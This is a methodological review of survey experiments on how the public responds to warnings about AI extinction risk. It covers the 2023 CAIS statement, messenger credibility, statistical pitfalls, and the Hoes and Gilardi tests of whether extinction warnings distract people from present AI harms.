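# Survey experiments on AI catastrophe warnings: who delivers them, what they say and whether they persuade

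## What these experiments measure and how to read them

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have been testing how the public reacts to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe or wipe out humanity. A prominent warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on 30 May 2023. The signatories agreed that the world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of AI wiping out humanity, as with other threats to whole societies, like nuclear war and pandemics.

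More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed the statement, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The academics included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center's web page lists Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists" and Altman under "Other Notable Figures". So a reader who found the statement convincing might have been trusting the scientists, the companies, or people who count as both.

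The organisers hoped their warning would persuade people. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they wrote that they wanted to bring extinction risk further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming cranky. Critics worried that if an extinction warning (a message that AI could end humanity or permanently remove its control over its future) did persuade people, it might draw attention away from present harms, meaning the damage AI already does or is about to do, such as bias, misinformation and job loss. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply published on the website fast.ai the next day, questioned whether the threat was as pressing as the war in Ukraine or climate change. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an editorial in the journal Nature, added that doomsday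 talk helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had already said in the press release that governments and industry should confront both kinds of risk.

These disagreements are partly about how ordinary people respond to a message, which researchers can check. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, named the critics' worry the "distraction hypothesis" and tested it with three survey experiments.

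### How a survey experiment works

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly split respondents into groups, show each group different material and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior views about AI, as well as in traits the researchers didn't measure. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the material is the likely cause.

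One group, the control group, usually sees no message or an unrelated one, which provides a baseline for comparison. Hoes and Gilardi ran an experiment with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed some people five news headlines about existential threats from AI, others five about immediate risks and others five about benefits, each with a short opening text. The control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in how sensational they were.

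A before-and-after study, which asks the same people the same questions before and after a message, is weaker. Without a control group, researchers can't tell whether the message changed people's minds, or whether they guessed what the researchers wanted or simply answered differently the second time. Random assignment doesn't affect who is in the sample to begin with. Hoes and Gilardi recruited through Prolific, an opt-in panel whose members sign up to take surveys, usually for pay.

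A harder problem is that in real life the speaker and the words tend to change together. In March 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) noted that executives of the major AI companies had not backed that letter. They did sign the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which demanded no restrictions. A later "Superintelligence Statement" called for restrictions, and as of October 2025 no leader of an AI company had signed it, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. If the public liked the May statement best, we couldn't tell whether that was because of the signatures or the milder wording.

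An experiment can separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the text by holding the text fixed and changing only the name on it. A social psychology textbook from Macmillan describes the classic version, in which participants read the same article on whether shops should sell antihistamines without a prescription. Half believed it came from a medical journal and half believed it came from a supermarket magazine. The medical journal group agreed more. To study speaker and content at once, researchers need to test every combination, so two speakers and two texts require four separate groups. *Argumentation Explicitness and Persuasive Effect* (1998) lists persuasion experiments from 1966 and 1972 that varied whether a message cited its sources but also changed other features.

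### Why the messenger might matter

The messenger is the person or group to whom a message is attributed. Most research on messengers builds on work by the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues, who divided credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. Expertise is how much the audience thinks the speaker knows the truth, and trustworthiness is how confident they are that the speaker will tell it. People may think the head of an AI company knows a great deal about AI but still distrust what that person says because of a financial interest in selling it.

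People who cannot or will not weigh an argument may rely on a shortcut such as "experts' statements are valid", as *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* explains. Even people who do weigh the argument may read it more charitably when it comes from an expert. *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), a review of five decades of studies, found that more credible sources are generally more persuasive but can be less persuasive under some conditions.

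The advantage may also be small. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing* (Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 comparisons of expert and non-expert sources of health claims on social media and found an average expert advantage of 0.20 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.009 to 0.387. Results varied widely between studies, and in one of the reviewed experiments, experts with few followers did worse than ordinary users. Health is a special case because a patient without medical training may know things about an illness that a doctor doesn't, and it is not clear that anyone has comparable experience with human extinction.

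Shared identity is another reason to expect an effect. In *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments*, American partisans were less open to arguments from the other party than from their own. Audiences also resist a message when they can see that the speaker stands to gain from it, as *Who do we follow online?* describes for health influencers who push products. By the same logic, people who speak against their own interest should be unusually believable, because listeners can't easily attribute the message to self-interest. It is disputed whether AI executives who warn about AI are doing this, since a columnist quoted by the Los Angeles Times thought the doom talk was good marketing.

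### Four kinds of outcome

A warning can change how likely people think a catastrophe is, how concerned they feel, which policies they support, or what they do. Studies often blur these outcomes, even though people can be high on one and low on another. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) describes a survey of 2,407 American adults, a majority of whom agreed with the May statement. The median respondent put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 15%, which is very high if taken at face value. Yet an estimated 68% of adults would say they worry at most a little about AI in daily life.

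Question wording can mix up the outcomes without anyone noticing. In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. They later decided that this question combined how probable the problem was with how bad it would be, and in the next two experiments they asked about likelihood and impact separately. They also recorded support for a petition on responsible AI separately from signing one. Signing is a behavioural outcome, which means something respondents do rather than an opinion or intention they report.

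People can find a message credible without being persuaded by it. In *Message Source Credibility and E-Cigarette Harm Perceptions among Young Adults*, participants who received an expert's message rated it as more credible than those who received a peer's, but the two groups did not detectably differ in how harmful they thought e-cigarettes were or in whether they intended to use them. A poll showing that people trust scientists about AI is therefore weak evidence that scientists change minds about AI.

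*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) draws on earlier work in which the average difference in persuasiveness between two versions of a message was about the same whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If that holds for AI, an opinion question may still be a reasonable guide to which of two warnings works better, even if it is a poor guide to how many people either one would move to act.

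### Reading the numbers

Each comparison between groups comes with a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the message had no effect. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so about one in twenty tests of an effect that doesn't exist will produce a false alarm. Researchers can raise that rate by trying several analyses and keeping the one that gives a significant result. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (Brysbaert, 2019) cites a demonstration that such habits can push it from 5% to over 30%. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers file their hypotheses and planned analyses before they see the data.

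Preregistration does not solve the problem of running many tests. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if all of them were false, we would still expect about three to be significant by chance. Researchers therefore adjust p-values upwards when they run many tests. The crudest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Adjustment can change a result drastically. In Hoes and Gilardi's second experiment, extinction headlines appeared to raise the judged likelihood of immediate risks by 0.36 points on a ten-point scale, with a p-value of 0.03. After adjustment, the p-value was 0.37, which is little or no evidence of an effect.

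A gap of 0.36 points on a ten-point scale is hard to compare with a gap on a five-point scale. A standardised effect, usually written *d*, makes them comparable by dividing the difference between groups by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual answers. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, though Brysbaert puts the typical effect in psychology at about 0.4. With an effect of 0.2, a randomly chosen person who saw the message will score higher than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

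Any such figure is an estimate, and its 95% confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. With 400 people in each of two groups, the interval extends about 0.14 on either side, so if the measured effect is 0.20, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.34.

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for the number of people needed in each group:

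n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the 0.05 significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An effect of 0.20 requires 393 people per group, so 400 is enough. An effect of 0.10 requires about 1,570 per group, because halving the effect quadruples the sample needed.

If the true effect is 0.10, a study with 400 participants per group has about a 29% chance of detecting it. With groups of that size, only estimates above roughly 0.14 reach significance, so every study that detects the effect also exaggerates it. On average, those studies would report an effect of about 0.18, nearly double the true one.

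This is a particular problem for research on messengers, because a study that compares a scientist with a chief executive is comparing two warnings, and the effects of two messages usually differ less than the effects of a message and silence. In Naqvi and colleagues' field, teaching methods typically outperform no teaching by 0.7 to 1.0 but outperform each other by only 0.1 to 0.3. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 meta-analyses, covering 1,149 studies, of choices such as telling a story or citing statistics. The median advantage of the better version was equivalent to a *d* of about 0.2, and for 28 of the 30 choices, the plausible range for the next study included a result in the opposite direction. They stress that a small difference does not mean persuasion fails, since both messages can work well.

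In small experiments, it is also easy to conclude that two messengers differ because only one had a significant effect, a mistake that the methods blog Data Colada considers very common. Suppose that, with 400 people per group, a scientist's warning beats the control group by 0.18 and a chief executive's beats it by 0.10. Only the first result is significant, but it would be wrong to report that scientists persuade and executives don't, because the difference between them is 0.08, give or take 0.14, and the executive could be the better messenger.

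Testing whether a messenger persuades some groups more than others requires an even larger sample. Whether a scientist's warning works better on Democrats than on Republicans, for example, is a difference between two effects, which statisticians call an interaction. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average effect. Its estimate is also twice as noisy, so the interaction is four times harder to detect and requires four squared, or 16, times the sample. The multiplier is smaller when the groups differ more sharply, and no larger sample is needed if the message works on one party and has no effect on the other.

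Tests of the distraction hypothesis differ from the usual case because the interesting finding would be no effect. A non-significant result is not enough to show this, since a small study can easily miss a real rise or drop in concern. Researchers have to show that any change is too small to matter. Brysbaert estimates that it takes about 430 people per group to establish that an effect lies within 0.2 of zero in either direction, and a study of that size could still miss a fall in concern of 0.1.

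## Extinction warnings tested before and after exposure

Few of the early studies of extinction warnings had anywhere near 400 people per group, and most had no control group. Researchers either asked people whether they agreed with a warning or questioned them before and after they read, watched or heard one.

### Agreement with the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that polls Americans about AI, ran its survey on the extinction statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, a few days after the Center for AI Safety released it. It recruited respondents through Prolific, so it adjusted the results to match the adult population on age, education, party and other traits. It estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% against.

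Everyone in the survey saw the statement, so there was no control group, and the 59% could all be people who already thought that way.

Americans' worry about AI did not jump noticeably after the statement came out. Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April and again in June how much they worried about AI in daily life. The share who did not worry at all fell from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April one, where 50% would mean no difference. This is weak evidence that the statement failed to alarm people, because it had been public for only three or four days and other AI news could have pushed worry in either direction.

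People can also easily agree with a warning when they don't have to weigh it against other issues. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, studied attitudes to extinction from any cause. In one American sample, 62.7% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When the researchers asked another American sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Some of the 59% who endorsed the AI statement would probably rank AI similarly low.

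For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample of 1,101 people to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed with the statement. The most common reason, at 36%, was that other problems mattered more. Climate change came up often, although the statement doesn't mention it. Another 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought AI was not a threat yet. Only 2.9% brought up science fiction. Younger people who disagreed were more likely than older ones to cite other priorities (43.3% against 27.8%).

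Many of these people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Someone can reject that comparison and still want governments to regulate AI, so a version of the statement without it might have won more agreement. It might also have lost people who found the comparison sobering. The comments aren't enough to tell which effect would be larger, partly because people are often wrong about why they hold an opinion. An experiment could test this by showing half the respondents the full statement and the rest a version without the comparison.

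### Articles and videos about AI and extinction

Alexia Georgiadis ran one of the earlier before-and-after studies in December 2022, months before the statement. She did the work for the Existential Risk Observatory, an advocacy group that wants the public to know more about threats to human survival, and the Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes it. Georgiadis recruited American and Dutch adults through Prolific for ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading an article or watching a video. The material included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, a video of Elon Musk, articles from Vox and Salon, and two pieces from the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

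Georgiadis asked people to list, in order, three events that could cause human extinction in the next century, and recorded an effect if AI entered the list or moved up it. She also asked for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction in the same period, and recorded an effect if that number rose.

On the list question, an average of 40% of participants showed an effect, with a range of 26% to 64% depending on the article or video. On the percentage question, the average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. It rose 4.8 points more after videos than after articles.

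The scoring rule for the percentage question has a serious flaw, because it counts a fall the same as no change. Most people have no settled figure for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, so if they answer twice, some will go from 10% to 15% and others from 15% to 10%. Suppose that 100 people learn nothing from a message, and 30 go up, 30 go down by the same amount and 40 repeat their answer. The average stays the same, but under this rule the message raised awareness among 30% of them, a result that a blank page could also have produced.

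A reader of the summary suggested using the average change instead, and the Existential Risk Observatory replied that the full paper also reports it. The average rise of 6.8 points is more useful because decreases offset increases in the average.

The list question, which asks people to name three things that could end the human race, has a different problem. Only about 7% of participants named AI at the start, so almost nobody could drop it from their list afterward. The articles and videos probably caused most of the additions, since 40% of people are unlikely to add AI by chance. But people who have just watched a video about AI ending the human race will tend to name AI even if their beliefs haven't changed. Participants can also easily guess what the researcher wants when the same question appears before and after a video, which can lead to what psychologists call a demand effect.

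Fifty people per survey is also very few. If about half of them show an effect, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.14

Each survey's margin of error is 14 percentage points in either direction, so a video that scored 50% might have a true rate anywhere from 36% to 64%. The margin for the gap between two such surveys is about 20 points. Even if every article and video had the same true rate of 40%, the results of ten surveys would typically span about 21 points by chance. The actual spread was 38 points, so some of the material probably worked better, or worked better in one country, but most of the ranking is unreliable.

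The group repeated the exercise in April 2023 with seven surveys of 50 Americans. Two posts describe the results. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* lists a CNN item featuring the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a CNBC item featuring Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University. The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-Risk in the News* reports that the list question showed an effect for 52% of people who read an article from The Economist and about 30% of those who saw Fox News material. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC and Time, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox surveys. The group suggested that reputable outlets were more persuasive.

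The design can't support a claim about messengers, because each outlet came with its own text, speakers and length. Time magazine's reputation also can't explain why two essays it published had different effects. The average estimate of extinction risk rose by 11 points, the most for any item, after an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known AI pessimist. It rose by about 4 points after an essay by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, no more than after the Fox News article.

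Longer studies have a further problem, because awareness can rise without any intervention. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share of Americans who named AI before seeing any material rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% later in 2026. The author suspects that faster AI progress and heavy media coverage caused the recent rise. A study that showed people a video in 2022 and questioned them again in 2026 would have found a large increase in awareness, most of which would have happened without the video. Researchers could subtract the change in a control group, which would have been exposed to the same news. The Observatory's own surveys were too short for news to affect the results, but they had no protection against demand effects.

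### Written arguments, with and without counterarguments

A 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which its author called a "small and scrappy poll", came closer to a proper baseline. The group surveyed around 570 Americans over four rounds, with 500 in the largest. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was and then gave a new estimate. The group introduced one of the eleven, a decoy, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it was only about how AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

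In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. Estimates rose by an average of about 1.3 percentage points after the genuine arguments. The arguments had a small effect at best. Roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time. Under the Observatory's scoring rule, the arguments would still have "worked" on a fifth of the sample.

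As with the e-cigarette messages, readers could rate a message highly without changing their minds. The decoy ranked third from the top for being compelling but third from the bottom at raising estimates. One reader sensibly explained that it was a good argument about music.

In the first round, AI Impacts showed counterarguments beneath the arguments. Of the participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates still called the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on balance. Different people took part in each round, so this was not a clean experiment, but three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them in the first round, which is unlikely to be chance. The result is uncomfortable for campaigners because, outside a survey, people often hear a warning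 and the reply to it together.

Answers also changed more often, in both directions, when people used a slider than when they typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to put a slider in the same place twice. Counting only increases would misclassify half of those accidental changes as persuasion.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. If participants were divided evenly, only about 45 read each argument, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. The result may also reflect the experts' own estimate, which the text put at around 5%, while the median participant had started at 11%. Anyone who started above 5% and trusted the experts enough to defer to them would have lowered their estimate.

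Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a smaller pilot with 20 friends and relatives and 80 people from Prolific. He randomly assigned each person to one of four texts: a summary of expert concern, an explanation of how AI systems can pursue goals too literally, an analogy about superintelligence, or a story in which humans gradually lose control. After participants had spent about three minutes on the material, he asked how it had affected their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for federal regulation. He reported that 79% were more concerned, including 21% who were "much more concerned", and that about 80% were more supportive of regulation.

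The study's design explains much of why these numbers are so large. Wilson didn't measure anyone's concern before the reading, so he relied on people's own accounts of how much they had changed. A person who was already worried and liked the text might well choose "more concerned" to show agreement with it. The question also made it obvious what kind of answer would please, and a fifth of the sample knew Wilson personally. Everyone read a warning, so there was no control group.

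Wilson did have a randomised comparison between the four texts, but with 25 people per text it was too small to be much use. The texts did not differ significantly in their effect on concern (p = 0.179) or support for regulation (p = 0.400). He nevertheless concluded that they had a moderate effect on concern, citing Cohen's *f* of 0.228. This is a misreading, because *f* in this design measures how far apart the four groups' averages are, relative to the spread of individual answers. It doesn't show whether reading any of the texts was better than reading nothing. His figure for regulation, 0.176, is about what chance would produce with groups of 25 if all four texts were equally effective.

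### A public talk at Harvard

The most recent before-and-after study tested a much longer warning. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then took questions for about 35 minutes from Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department and for another 13 minutes from the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that AI trained on human writing might understand human values better.

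*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey that attendees took on arrival and again at the end. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. The main question asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's sentence, which was also in the survey, rose from 93% to 96%.

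The change in the median overstates the talk's effect. People chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Kestin and Soares reported the midpoints, which are 20 points apart. The average rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. Agreement with the sentence had almost no room to rise, although the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

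Higher estimates may not lead people to give the problem more priority, either. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues persuaded people that a lower chance of human extinction was enough to make preventing it society's top priority. The median threshold fell from 20% to 9.5%. But when those people compared extinction with healthcare, education and other issues, they gave it no detectably higher priority than the control group did.

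The Harvard result that attracts most interest is that newcomers and experts responded differently. Of the 15 people who said they had previously heard "a little" about the topic, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and 20% lowered them. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the difference did not arise simply because the experts were already at the top of the scale. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments.

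But 20% of ten people is two people. Among the 32 attendees who knew "a great deal" without claiming to be experts, 22% went up. If experts had the same 22% chance of going up, nobody would go up in about 8% of groups of ten. The paper describes the evidence for a downward trend among experts as weak. The pattern across all levels of familiarity, with smaller rises among people who knew more, is more convincing. But attendees reported their prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just heard a lot of surprising arguments might decide they had known only "a little" beforehand, which would put the people who moved most into the newcomer group.

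The audience had also chosen to attend, and its views were unusual before the talk began. Kestin and Soares compare the 93% who already agreed with the extinction sentence with 70% in a 2023 national poll and about 40% in a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates. Self-selection doesn't by itself create a rise between the two questionnaires, but it limits who the result applies to. These people were willing to listen to Soares for an hour, which might have bored or annoyed a random group of Americans. The survey also lost 40 people who answered the first questionnaire but not the second. If unimpressed people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second questionnaire, the remaining sample would overstate how persuaded the audience was.

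Here too, people may have answered to please the researchers. Attendees answered questions about whether AI could kill everyone after one of the two researchers had argued for an hour that it could. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure and point out that anonymity reduces it without removing it. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of real changes in belief. That may be right, but people who wanted to show support for the speaker might also report higher estimates and more confidence.

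Kestin and Soares calculate that the pattern of rises and falls is 3,734 times more likely under the best-fitting rate of upward movement than if rises and falls were equally likely. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the result doesn't distinguish persuasion from politeness, because both would push answers up. A control audience that attended an equally engaging talk on another subject and answered the same questions would have helped to separate the two.

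### Comparisons with people who saw no warning

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to see either an expert statement on AI extinction or no statement, then compared their views. The gap is surprising given how much effort has gone into collecting signatures for such statements. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that communication centred on existential risk has not produced sustained public mobilisation. Without such an experiment, it is hard to know whether expert statements fail to persuade people or persuade them without getting them to act.

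The closest substitute is polling on the March 2023 pause letter. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and found that 69% supported a pause. In a second poll that month, the company divided respondents into three groups. Support was 58% among those who were asked only the question, 61% among those who were also told about the letter and 60% among those who were given arguments for and against a pause.

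Within the second poll, where the comparison is fair, mentioning the letter raised support for a pause by 3 points, and YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. Comparing the first poll with the bare question gives a misleading 11 points. The test was about a pause, not extinction, and it can't isolate the effect of the names because the longer wording added both the signatories and their reasons.

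In the second poll, YouGov also found that mentioning a possible cause of extinction makes people more likely to say they are concerned. A questionnaire that asks about AI and extinction may therefore change some answers before the video starts.

A student experiment at Oxford gives better evidence that a warning about AI catastrophe can change opinions, at least for a few minutes. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read an article about how AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about solutions and one moved from fear to hope. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% rated the existential risk from AI as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. Those readers were also a third as likely as the control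 group to rate it extremely low. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant differences between them.

Johanna advises caution because the study tested many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article per tone, so something other than fear or hope might explain the differences between them. But it had a control group, which makes it a better test of persuasion than the Observatory's surveys, Wilson's pilot or the Harvard event. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments also had one. The Oxford articles varied in tone but not in who was speaking, so we can't tell from them whether an expert's name would have added anything. Readers found the frightening article less credible than the others, and Johanna's analysis suggests that this weakened its effect on how risky they thought AI was.

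## Do extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms?

The Oxford experiment suggests that reading about an AI catastrophe makes people more worried about one. According to the distraction hypothesis, this added worry reduces their concern about present harms.

### What the critics claim

Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that AI companies produce research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They said neither the public nor regulators should be misled, and listed damage that AI products already do, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies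 distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender was still criticising the companies' warnings.

Nature's editors also argued that extinction talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate about regulation while other communities are left out. In their Noema essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and colleagues give a reason to expect a trade-off between concern about extinction and concern about present harms: people and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from each other about where to direct it.

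Other writers think we can attend to both present harms and extinction risks. The AI researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argued in Time that work on current problems could help prevent extinction threats (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

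If Price is right, some loss of attention to present harms might be worth accepting. Calling this loss a "distraction" assumes that extinction deserves less attention than it gets. An experiment can measure whether concern moves from one problem to another, but judging whether that shift is good requires a view on how much attention each problem deserves.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. Each experiment compared people who read headlines about AI's existential threats, immediate risks or benefits with a control group that read none.

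The experiments varied the content of the warnings but not who delivered them. Every headline was in the style of the same newspaper, so the results can't show whether a warning from a scientist or a chief executive would be more distracting. The uniform style keeps sensational writing from confusing the comparison, but critics think sensational writing is part of the problem, and real extinction headlines may be more dramatic than the ones ChatGPT produced.

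The researchers changed their questions between February and June. In February they asked about AI's "capability", a wording they later decided mixed probability with severity. In May they asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked about capability, likelihood and impact. In February and May each person rated one randomly chosen statement about existential risks, one about immediate risks and one about benefits. In June everyone rated all the statements.

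The extinction headlines made people take extinction more seriously. Without that effect, the experiments would have been a weak test of whether such warnings distract people from present harms. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risks by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. Both results remained significant after adjustment for multiple tests. On a ten-point version of the question in June, the rise was 0.31 points, with a p-value of 0.04 before adjustment and 0.25 after.

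The table gives every result Hoes and Gilardi report for the effect of extinction headlines on views of immediate risks, compared with the control group.

| Experiment | Question about immediate risks | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Capability | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| May | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| May | Impact | 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
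| June | Capability | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| June | Capability | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| June | Likelihood | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| June | Impact | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are increases, including the only one that is clearly significant after adjustment. This is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. One possible explanation is that a warning about AI makes people more suspicious of AI in general, so they rate every kind of harm a little higher.

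Respondents were also much more concerned about present harms to begin with. In June, every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate risks than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential risks include human extinction. Perhaps people gave high scores to anything that sounded bad, or found extinction too remote to rate. Either way, the impact question may not be a very good measure of how bad people think an outcome would be, and it produced the only result suggesting that extinction warnings distract from present harms.

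### How large a fall could the experiments have missed?

That result, the 0.42-point fall in May, has an adjusted p-value of 0.051, which is too close to the usual 0.05 threshold to treat as a clear null result. The June experiment asked the impact question again but found a rise of 0.11.

The published June estimate is not significant (0.11, p = 0.45), but the headlines may still have affected perceived impact. We can calculate an approximate confidence interval from these two numbers to see which effects remain possible.

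In a two-sided test, a p-value of 0.45 means that the estimate lies about 0.755 standard errors from zero. (The standard error is how much an estimate typically varies from one sample to the next.) So:

standard error ≈ 0.11 ÷ 0.755 ≈ 0.146

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × 0.146 ≈ 0.285

95% interval ≈ 0.11 ± 0.285, or about −0.18 to 0.40

The true effect in June could plausibly have been anything from a fall of 0.18 points to a rise of 0.40. The average would fall by 0.18 if 18 people in every 100 lowered their rating by one point and everyone else kept theirs the same. The experiment therefore rules out a large fall, including one of 0.42, but it doesn't rule out a fall of 0.1. The same calculation gives about −0.18 to 0.32 for likelihood and −0.11 to 0.39 for capability on the ten-point scale.

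Whether a fall of 0.1 points would matter is a judgement call. It is tiny for one reader, but a critic could reply that millions of people see these headlines repeatedly. The best way to settle this would have been to decide in advance the smallest fall that would be worth worrying about, then check whether the interval excluded it. The interval for the June impact result excludes a fall of 0.2 points but not one of 0.1.

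The paper's title, which states that existential risk narratives "do not distract", is therefore a little too strong. Hoes and Gilardi are more careful in their results, where they report no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. The evidence supports Hoes's more limited claim in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones.

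It would also be too quick to dismiss the May result as a fluke that the June experiment corrected. The p-value in May was below 0.005, so the standard error was at most about 0.15. The two impact estimates are 0.53 points apart, and the standard error of that gap is at most:

√(0.15² + 0.146²) ≈ 0.21

The gap between the May and June estimates is about 2.5 times its standard error. If both experiments measured the same effect, a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time. Differences between the experiments may therefore explain some of it. For example, half of the May sample was British, and the June participants had rated more statements. A simple average of the two estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points, with an interval from roughly −0.36 to 0.05, which is less reassuring than the June result alone.

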